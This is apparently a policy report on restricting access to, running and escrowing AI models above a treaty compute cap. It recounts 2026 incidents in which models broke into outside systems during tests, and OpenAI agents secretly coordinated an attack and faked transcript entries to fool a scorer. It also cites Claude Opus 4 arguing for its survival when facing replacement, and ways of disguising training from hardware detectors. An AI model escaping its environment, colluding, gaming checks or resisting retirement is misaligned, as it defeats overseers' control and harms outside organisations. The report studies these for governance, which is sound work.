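Keeping smallpox virus for research was meant to be temporary. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying both collections. In 1999 it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it let the stocks remain for approved research without a new date. It returned to the question in 2011 and 2014 but still set no date. Supporters of destruction argue that the essential research is finished and that any stock could escape. The United States and Russia have argued that they need live virus to develop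 better drugs and vaccines. An over-cap model held for research could easily stay in custody indefinitely too, because there is usually another useful project to propose.

Inspections also cover only the places that governments declare. In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus that apparently dated from the 1950s. The CDC grew live virus from two of them. People had apparently forgotten the vials rather than hidden them. Copies of model weights are easier to forget, because ordinary backups create them.

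A more serious failure involved a government that was a custodian. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union secretly developed and produced smallpox as a weapon while it held one of the authorised collections. If he is right, the purpose limit applied to Soviet laboratories only where the government chose to enforce it.

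Custody of the original also matters less once others can rebuild it. In 2018 a Canadian team described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. Cheaper training would similarly make it easier for others to rebuild over-cap models.

The smallpox system has probably kept many people from obtaining the virus, and its approval process is the best available precedent for deep access to weights. But it serves a small number of scientists and no paying customers, and it couldn't handle the applicants for Anthropic's Defense tier. A treaty could use both methods, with approval by category for people who only send queries and approval by project for anyone who needs access to a model's internals.

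### Whether building a successor counts as research

The smallpox committee can ask whether a project needs live virus and serves public health. AI research is harder to sort by purpose. Bucknall and Trager's definition of alignment research includes making systems more honest and more helpful, and a more helpful model is also a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came largely out of alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Evaluators have to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities to measure them.

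Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 meant the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development without telling the user, according to the system card passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' fears that this would stop academics from measuring the model's performance or doing AI research in the public interest. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic soon apologised and made the safeguards visible.

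Making the blocks visible was clearly right, since a researcher can't trust results that the provider may have degraded. But two other objections remain. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a blog post by mkotlikov, points out that a frontier training run and a small company's own model use the same code patterns, so a classifier can't tell from a request how large the project is. The other objection is about authority. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, quoted by Futurism, took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Security professionals whom the classifiers block can apply for an exemption, but AI researchers seem to have no comparable programme.

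Using an over-cap model to help build a larger successor should not count as research, because the cap exists to prevent such successors. Using one to work on smaller, legal models is a harder case. If an over-cap model helped find a way to train equally capable models with half the compute, the effect would be the same as doubling the cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already restricts research into more efficient training, and a purpose limit should bar over-cap models from doing the same work.

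Reviewers could judge projects more easily by what they produce, which can be inspected, than by their field. A report on the model's behaviour or a patch for a browser would be acceptable. New weights, training code, training data or chip designs would need specific permission, which a panel could grant for safety repairs. This wouldn't settle every case, because a published interpretability result might also help someone train better models.

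The developer knows its model best, but it competes with many of the applicants for access and gains from building the successor itself. A national government would have its own interests, as the White House's concern about computing capacity suggests. An international panel would be slower, and the draft treaty's rules would let the United States or China block its decisions. The delay seems tolerable for the few projects that need internal access or could improve AI training, while providers keep approving routine users under published criteria. The panel should also review projects by the developer, whose staff have the deepest access and the most use for a successor.

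## Limits on inference compute and scale of deployment

A security firm with approved access can still run an over-cap model on as many tasks as it can pay for. An inference limit restricts how much any user can run the model. It could apply to the chips that run the model, the number of tasks it works on at once, or the time it spends on each.

### Why the amount of running matters

A model can achieve more with more inference compute, even if its weights stay fixed. Many copies can attack many targets at once. Faster chips finish the same attack sooner, perhaps before the defender has installed a patch. Longer reasoning can let a model solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong.

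In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The operator can instead run fewer copies that reason for longer. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

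An inference limit mainly reduces large-scale misuse. It may also reduce the risk of losing control, because people have fewer copies to supervise and a developer has less AI labour for building a successor. It does nothing to prevent theft, and a thief would ignore it.

### What longer reasoning gains

Inference scaling means using more compute to run a model so that it gives better results. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. According to Ord, this helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming.

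One of the clearest measurements comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network that suggests moves with a search that runs the network thousands of times to look ahead. The full system reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

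The evidence for language models is less clear. OpenAI's charts for o1, its September 2024 reasoning model, show scores on a hard mathematics test rising with inference compute. o1's successor, o3, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest model in the series. Ord also relies on a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, which suggests that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference.

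Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed cap, that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the loosest. At Epoch AI's exchange rate between inference and training compute, that much extra inference is worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much training, so Ord's thousandfold gain is possible if performance doesn't level off first.

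In a February 2025 version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expected rapid growth in inference to "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October, Ord thought only that it might undermine them, and pointed out that models with the most training can use extra inference too, so they will probably remain the most capable. This is a fair defence of a cap on new models, but it makes existing over-cap models more worrying, since they already have the training and nobody limits their inference. Ord's measurements don't cover the models of 2026, so a regulator can't use them to estimate how much Mythos 5 or Kimi K3 would gain from extra inference.

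*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the compute thresholds in the EU, US and UK rules attach no obligations to inference. The EU's code of practice is a partial exception, since it requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. Ord recommends that regulators test models with large inference budgets. A limit on inference would make those tests more informative, because testers could run the model with the most inference compute anyone may lawfully use.

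### Five possible limits

A cap on operations per second limits the combined speed of the chips at one site. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals with such caps. *A Narrow Path* caps speed at 10^19 FLOP per second and requires a licence from 10^17, while *Keep the Future Human* caps it at 10^20 and requires a licence from 10^18. The two caps correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no fixed cap, but its technical body may restrict the speed or memory bandwidth of chips in declared facilities.

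Operators can spread inference over many sites much more easily than they can spread training. A treaty would therefore also need to limit the total number of chips assigned to a model across all sites.

One set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once, so a limit on simultaneous copies should count streams, meaning the separate sequences of text that the model is producing at a given moment.

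A limit on tokens per task would restrict longer reasoning directly. The four providers in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) already meter tokens, including those a model uses for reasoning, and cap each customer's rate of use. In May 2026 Anthropic's caps ranged from 50 to 4,000 requests a minute. Defining a task is harder than metering tokens, because a user can split a large problem into many requests or send them from several accounts.

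Regulators could also limit how long a model may work before a person must approve further work. This would give supervisors regular chances to catch a model that has misunderstood its task or is pursuing something else. But a model can save notes in a file, so a user could end one session and have a new one continue the work without approval. The limit would have little effect unless the provider linked the sessions and the person approving them had time to read what the model had done.

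Only a model's operator can count its tokens, streams or hours, so limits on these suit closed models. Inspectors can count chips no matter who holds the weights, provided they know where the chips are.

### A large model on 16 chips

The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1,280 GB of memory. That is enough to hold the weights of a top open model, which take up roughly 1 TB, with about 280 GB left for the text the model is processing.

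Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than Kimi K3, and needs the usual two operations per parameter for each token. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so assume they reach only 10 percent of their peak speed.

Tokens per second ≈ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.10) / (2 × 100 × 10^9) ≈ 7,900

The cluster could run about 160 streams at 50 tokens a second each. If each stream worked ten times as fast as a person, the low end of Amodei's range, together they would do the work of about 1,600 people on tasks the model can handle alone. The owner could also use the whole cluster on a single problem. If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, the cluster could generate 10,000 times as many in about three and a half hours.

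The same assumptions show how much each proposed limit would allow:

| Processing speed (FLOP per second) | What the proposal requires | H100s | Streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 | Monitoring above this level (Scher and colleagues) | 16 | 160 |
| 10^17 | A licence (*A Narrow Path*) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10^18 | A licence (*Keep the Future Human*) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^19 | Prohibition above this level (*A Narrow Path*) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
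| 10^20 | Prohibition above this level (*Keep the Future Human*) | 100,000 | 1 million |

Any limit in this range could stop a company from serving an over-cap model to the whole public, but it couldn't stop a criminal group from running the model. A few dozen streams are enough to plan an attack or search a company's software for flaws. Lowering the limit below 16 H100s wouldn't help much, because inspectors would have to find clusters even smaller than those the draft treaty exempts.

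A cap on memory might restrict inference with the largest models better than a cap on speed. Kimi K3 belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, that many parameters would take up 1.5 TB, so the model probably wouldn't fit on 16 H100s without further compression. Barnett mentions a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as a possible answer to training spread over many sites, and such a limit could also restrict inference. A limit of 640 GB, the memory of eight H100s, would exclude a 1 TB model.

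Owners could get around a memory limit by compressing the weights, keeping some of them in slower ordinary memory, or linking two small clusters. Some over-cap models are also small enough to run within the limit. At four bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120B needs about 60 GB, which fits on one H100.

### Checking what the chips are doing

To enforce an inference limit, inspectors would have to know whether chips are running a model or training one, which model it is, and how much output it produces. Researchers have built prototypes for some of these checks.

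Telling training from inference is the most advanced part. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Using the probe's recordings, a classifier distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The step that updates the weights was particularly easy to recognise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses readings from the chip itself and was given examples of 59 training jobs disguised as other work. Those readings are easier to collect than the probe's, but an operator could fake them.

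Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that detection rates for both kinds of classifier fell to 43–88 percent on some disguises they hadn't been trained on. An extra test for weight updates raised detection for one of them back to at least 98 percent. Kimpson instead recorded the GPU's supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

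The model in Kimpson's experiment had only 168 million parameters, and the operator didn't adapt to the detector. An operator could also sabotage the method by secretly training while inspectors made their reference recordings. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 of permitted work hid one covert run completely and raised no alarm.

Detecting training from the power draw of a whole data center has so far been tested only in simulations. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm in power draw when many chips go through each training step together. Their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. By varying the work in each step, an operator could hide up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs.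 In small-scale training, runs disguised this way needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

These methods help to enforce a training cap, but they are not enough to enforce a limit on inference. Kimpson looked for hidden training, but extra inference would probably look much more like the permitted work than training does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already mixes them. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and training then updates its weights based on the results. An operator could generate the attempts in a facility licensed for inference and update the weights elsewhere.

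Finding out which model is running requires attestation, in which a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a computer) signs a statement about the code it is running. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support this, but none of the four providers Ansari examined offers it for requests to its models. Ansari expects adding it to take two to three years of integration work.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights, but such proofs are still very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out the more practical goal of a proof that covers a commercial model as deployed and that anyone can check on an ordinary processor. Such a proof would tolerate small numerical errors and a limited share of violations.

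Re-computing samples is much cheaper. A language model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ, and the provider's software adds random noise to the scores before choosing. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the inspector generate the noise gᵢ from the same starting number, or seed. Both then choose the token with the highest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the setting that controls how random the output is. The inspector's score for a token is the difference between the highest z and the z of the token that the provider actually produced. It is zero when they agree, which happened for more than 98 percent of tokens. The remaining differences come mostly from rounding. A provider that secretly used a compressed version of the model would produce larger or more frequent differences, and the method could detect four-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

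The team has released working software for this check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) goes further, concluding that inspectors can reproduce outputs exactly if they know the key details of the provider's set-up. Both methods require running the same weights again. For a closed over-cap model, inspectors would have to work on the provider's premises or hold their own copy, which would be another target for theft.

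Re-running declared work also can't reveal work that the operator left out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The gateway is only a schematic design so far. Inspectors could also compare the declared tokens with what the chips could have produced, but this would be a loose check, because a cluster that normally runs at 10 percent of its peak speed has ample spare capacity for undeclared work.

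Counting chips requires no new technology. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would update their register of declared clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. This register sets an upper limit on inference at declared sites even if every software check fails.

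Undeclared chips are the main weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were comparable to H100s and their owners grouped them in sixteens, they would form about 62,500 clusters and could run about 10 million streams under the assumptions above. Most of those owners presumably aren't running such clusters, but a limit could still miss a lot of capacity.

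Ansari rates 15 of 20 methods for governing inference as already having a commercial basis, including token metering, rate limits and off-switches, but these ratings assume the provider cooperates. Ansari found no method adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. An inference limit therefore looks workable for companies whose government wants to enforce it. Between rival states, a limit would still depend mostly on chip counts and on-site inspectors.

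### Containing a model and preventing its training

Barnett argues that containing a dangerous model is much harder than preventing its training, because inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, not only the large ones that could train it. A 16-chip cluster, for example, would need about two years to reach the strictest training cap but could run a finished over-cap model the same day.

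Training also leaves many copies of the weights, because developers hold them on many chips at once and save versions as they go, so there may never be a single file to guard. Somebody may also have taken a copy before surveillance started. Barnett's minimum for a catastrophically dangerous model is to monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for attempts to remove the weights. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or ensure that chips run only approved models. Even these measures might not be enough if the weights got out.

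Barnett himself raises the objection that a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. Ord adds that stolen weights are worth less to a thief who still has to pay for most of the computing. Both points hold for someone who wants to offer a rival service or automate a large research programme, but much less for someone who needs excellent results on a few tasks, such as designing a weapon. Ord acknowledges that inference scaling could increase this kind of misuse.

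Another objection is that preventing training will get harder too. Barnett reports estimates that algorithms become between three and sixty times as efficient each year. At the low end, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips would fit on 16 within about six years. At the high end, this would take about a year and a half. The gap between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it would then have largely closed. Barnett's regime restricts research for this reason, so his argument depends on those restrictions working.

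The comparison also depends on who has the weights. Barnett is right about open-weight models, because nobody can monitor every cluster that might run Kimi K2.7 or DeepSeek-V3. With a closed model, inspectors can concentrate on the few companies that hold it. Guarding those companies' sites might even be easier than policing training worldwide, but one theft would permanently end that advantage.

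## Whether restricting users reduces the risk of losing control of a model

Most of the restrictions discussed so far limit who may use an over-cap model or what they may do with it. These restrictions help against misuse, but loss of control starts with the model and can happen even when the user is a careful engineer doing lawful work.

The case for restricting users anyway goes like this:

1. A model can do harm on its own only while it is running, with tools to act through and permission to use them.
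2. Admitting fewer users, and vetting them, means fewer such runs.
3. Vetted users supervise their runs better than the public would.
4. So restricting users lowers the risk.

In 2026, models from several companies attacked real organisations while their developers or specialist testers were running them. Few regimes could restrict use to a more select group, so these incidents are a good test of whether restricting users reduces the risk of losing control of a model.

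### What went wrong in the 2026 tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises, all built by one outside partner, connected to the internet. Seven runs went wrong, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. The earliest took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

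In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three cases mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models seemed to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September the company had revised this view and also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

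Mythos 5 was the worst case. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, but fresh copies of the model were much more likely to see signs of a real system when researchers showed them the same outputs one at a time. Editing the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the assigned task. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but it thinks it made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by dropping some exercises designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries, such as giving up when a task is impossible. Employees had found the version trained without those exercises more usable.

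AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case from late July, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported 19 actions outside the task, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). Meta and Google have confirmed similar events with their own models.

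OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case, in which the company's agents, meaning models that work through long tasks with tools, escaped their isolated test environments in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The faked entries the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

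None of these incidents was a full loss of control, since the companies could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. But it took them a long time to understand. OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity before the end of the month. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs did not come until 19 July.

### Whether harm requires tools and permissions

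The premise looks right so far, since all these attacks went through the internet and Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

A model can gain access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI had not given its agents internet access or a way to contact one another, but they got both by exploiting flaws, some previously unknown, in an internal service that supplied software packages. They needed that service as a starting point, and a model with fewer connections has fewer flaws to find. Even so, a regulator has to ask what a model could reach if it tried, as well as what it has permission to reach.

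A model can also do harm without tools, by giving bad advice or writing faulty code that a person later runs. A single run may be enough to cause harm. If a model copied its weights to an outside server, as Barnett fears future systems could, the list of approved users would no longer matter. Anthropic reported that Claude had not done this in any of the first three incidents.

### Whether fewer users means fewer dangerous runs

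A single user can run many agents. OpenAI alone launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company that loses its customers also has idle chips, which it may well use to run its own agents. Only a limit on inference would prevent that.

Some runs are also far more dangerous than others, and the kind of run seems to matter more than the number. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, about one in 23,500, had gone wrong. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious as the four it reported. Most of the runs in this larger search probably had no internet access, so the search doesn't show how the models would behave with it.

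A simple formula shows why. If N is the number of runs and q is the average chance that a run ends in harm,

expected harmful runs = N × q.

Restricting users may lower N, but it can raise q if the remaining users run the model with fewer protections. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. If the same ratio held everywhere, a company that eliminated 99 percent of its runs but ran the rest without those protections could expect as many harmful runs as before. The ratio comes from one test and probably varies a great deal, but restricting users could easily raise q, because those who remain tend to need the unprotected version.

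### Whether vetted users supervise better

AISI is about as well qualified as a user can be, yet agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. It disclosed them within about a week, whereas some of the runs at Anthropic's partner went unnoticed for months. METR (2026) is a better example, since its initial scan had found no evidence by late August that agents had hacked outsiders during its own tests. But METR also disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models, so vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that only vetted people will use its access.

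Vetted users may also get less protection against the model itself. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely, but approved partners use Mythos 5 without those classifiers. The provider has more reason to trust these users, but it has also removed a barrier to the model's own actions.

Even experts can't review everything an agent does. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

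Automated supervision has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

Partner programmes mostly check identity and purpose, which are poor predictors of whether anyone will be monitoring an agent 30 hours into a task. A provider could also require good supervision as a condition of access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, check that the task can be solved and monitor the run as it happens. The company was still preparing similar guidance for Mythos 5 partners.

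### The developer's own use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally before offering them to customers, possibly with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticizes safety policies that concentrate on tests before public release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but an AI model can do serious damage before it is released.

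Restrictions on customers would not have affected several of the models involved in the incidents. Two of the four models in Anthropic's assessment were an early version of Opus 4.6 and a research model that the company used internally. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some of the trouble began in training, when a model has no user in the ordinary sense. The first message that one of OpenAI's agents left for others dates from a training run in May.

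A compute cap would reduce this part of the risk, because nobody could train a larger model and there would be no early versions of one to lose control of. But developers would still have unreleased models and old checkpoints, and could keep post-training them below the treaty's ceiling. OpenAI's agents learned some of their bad behavior during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

A company's own agents may also have wide access to its systems. Anthropic reports that by April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. The agents at OpenAI later gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A customer's agent would normally have to break into the company before it could try to gain such access.

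The third concern is that a model could automate AI research. Barnett argues that such a model could make rapid progress on algorithms through inference alone, without a forbidden training run. The model would also weaken any rule aimed at human researchers. A developer could then comply with a total ban on serving customers while using all its chips to find ways of getting more out of the permitted compute.

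METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most direct assessment of internal use. METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its assessment ended before most of the incidents took place.

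On the other hand, the developer can inspect and switch off its own agents, and often has good protections that it hasn't applied. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Companies could probably make internal use safer than public use, but a treaty that regulates only customers gives them no reason to.

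### What public use reveals and what it risks

Restricting users can also make a model less safe, because users find faults. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that a staged public release lets a developer learn from its users. Anthropic's tests before release had missed the severity of the problem in Mythos 5, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Millions of people would create stranger situations by accident. If only a few approved users have the model, a fault may stay hidden until someone gives the model more authority.

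Public use probably would not have exposed this fault, though. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and the classifiers applied to public customers would have blocked it. The victims did not raise the alarm either, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Wide use reveals a fault only if someone examines the records or the harm is obvious.

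Wide use gives each fault more chances to do damage. An agent that ignores a boundary in a test may only waste a few hours, but it could do far more damage while handling a hospital's records or a company's payments. Some harms, such as a model undermining research at rival developers, require wide use.

Finding a fault early only helps developers if they are allowed to repair the model. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. These rates are probably inflated, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But they suggest that further training can help, and that a regime that froze Mythos 5 in its original form would preserve its faults.

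### Ten thousand copies or ten thousand users

Suppose that a model has a fault that appears in one setting out of 10,000, where a setting means the instructions, tools and surroundings of a run. If 10,000 users each run one copy in an independent setting, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent.

If one user runs 10,000 copies in the same setting, the chance of any failure is 0.01 percent, but if one copy fails, they all do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

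Scattered failures are easier to survive because a provider that spots one can fix the fault or withdraw the model before the next. When many copies fail together, there may be no earlier warning, and the copies may be able to help one another. Something close to this happened at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents faced the same obstacle in the same surroundings and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues concluded that together the agents achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

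Real copies are less uniform than the example assumes. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board and refused to take part. A single operator also has only one environment to secure and can stop every copy with one decision, while 10,000 users depend on the provider to stop them all. Still, one large user seems more dangerous than many small ones running the same total number of copies, if the copies can reach each other or a shared system. In that case, a rule that counts only users would wrongly rank the one large user as safer.

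### Which restrictions reduce which risk

The fourth step of the argument, that restricting users lowers the risk, therefore holds only if the model is run less overall, the remaining users keep the safeguards on, and someone watches the developer as well. Restricting users doesn't guarantee these conditions.

| Restriction | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | Large | Small, unless approval requires good supervision |
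| Limiting use to a stated purpose | Large | Small, unless it bars AI research |
| Classifiers that block harmful actions | Large | Potentially large, if they also cover internal runs |
| Limits on permissions and network access | Moderate | Large |
| Limits on the number of copies | Mainly on large-scale misuse | Moderate, and larger if copies can't communicate |
| Rules for the developer's internal use | Small, mainly on misuse by staff | Large |

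Limits on network access deserve priority because they protect against both a misconfigured test and a model that misreads its situation. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. OpenAI is separating risky work from the internet and from its other systems. OpenAI has found that a capable model can get through such a barrier, so a regulator shouldn't rely on one alone. These limits also make a model less useful, since an agent is valuable largely because it can act on real systems.

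Outsiders need to be able to check that companies follow rules on internal use. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers would get employee-level access to Anthropic's systems for safety reviews. That is much better than testing a finished product from outside, but it depends on the company's consent. The four companies in METR's risk report could redact non-public information about themselves, and could have withdrawn without public notice before approving its use. A treaty that obliges companies to admit outside researchers should extend that duty to unreleased models, training runs and internal tests.

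## Sealed escrow of model weights

In sealed escrow, a custodian holds the model's weights instead of the developer, and may release or run them only under conditions set in advance. Until those conditions are met, nobody runs the model, including the developer. Limits on users, purposes and computing, by contrast, leave the weights with the developer, which can still run the model.

| What happens to the model | What is left | Who can start it again |
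|---|---|---|
| The provider switches it off | Weights on the provider's servers | The provider, at any time |
| The owner keeps only a backup | Weights in the owner's storage | The owner, at any time |
| A custodian seals it in escrow | Encrypted weights | The custodian and key holders, under the agreed conditions |
| The owner deletes it | Nothing, if the owner found every copy | Nobody, without training it again |

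Companies that "retire" a model rarely delete it, and some retired models still run. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o and four other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left them in the API at the time. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company formally retired that model in January 2026 but still offers it to every paying user of its chat app. A treaty requiring companies to retire their over-cap models would have to define "retire".

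### Why keep the model at all

Under a compute cap, deleting an over-cap model is final, because training it again would be illegal, as well as expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Governments that disagree about how dangerous a model is can instead seal it now and decide later. The drawback is that a later government can reverse the decision to seal it, perhaps for worse reasons.

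A sealed model is also evidence. Anthropic could recreate the Mythos 5 incident in simulation only because it still had the model. Inspectors who suspect that someone is secretly running a sealed model might want to compare the suspect outputs with the sealed model's, and the best current method requires the sealed model's weights. Recording a large set of outputs before the model is sealed could let them do some of this work without breaking the seal.

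Governments might also want to keep sealed weights in reserve for emergencies. If criminals or a state outside the treaty attacked with a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, defenders would want a comparable model to find and fix flaws quickly. But the weights are useful only if someone also keeps the software and chips to run them.

The most disputed reason for keeping old weights is that the model itself may have interests. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists this as its most speculative reason. It also gives a safety reason based on tests in fictional scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement and misbehaved when it had no other way to resist. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less alarming if their weights survive, but it reports no measurement of this effect.

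In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research lab Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement. Newer ones are much less so, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation. Escrow wouldn't satisfy this objection to retirement, since a sealed model is also out of service.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

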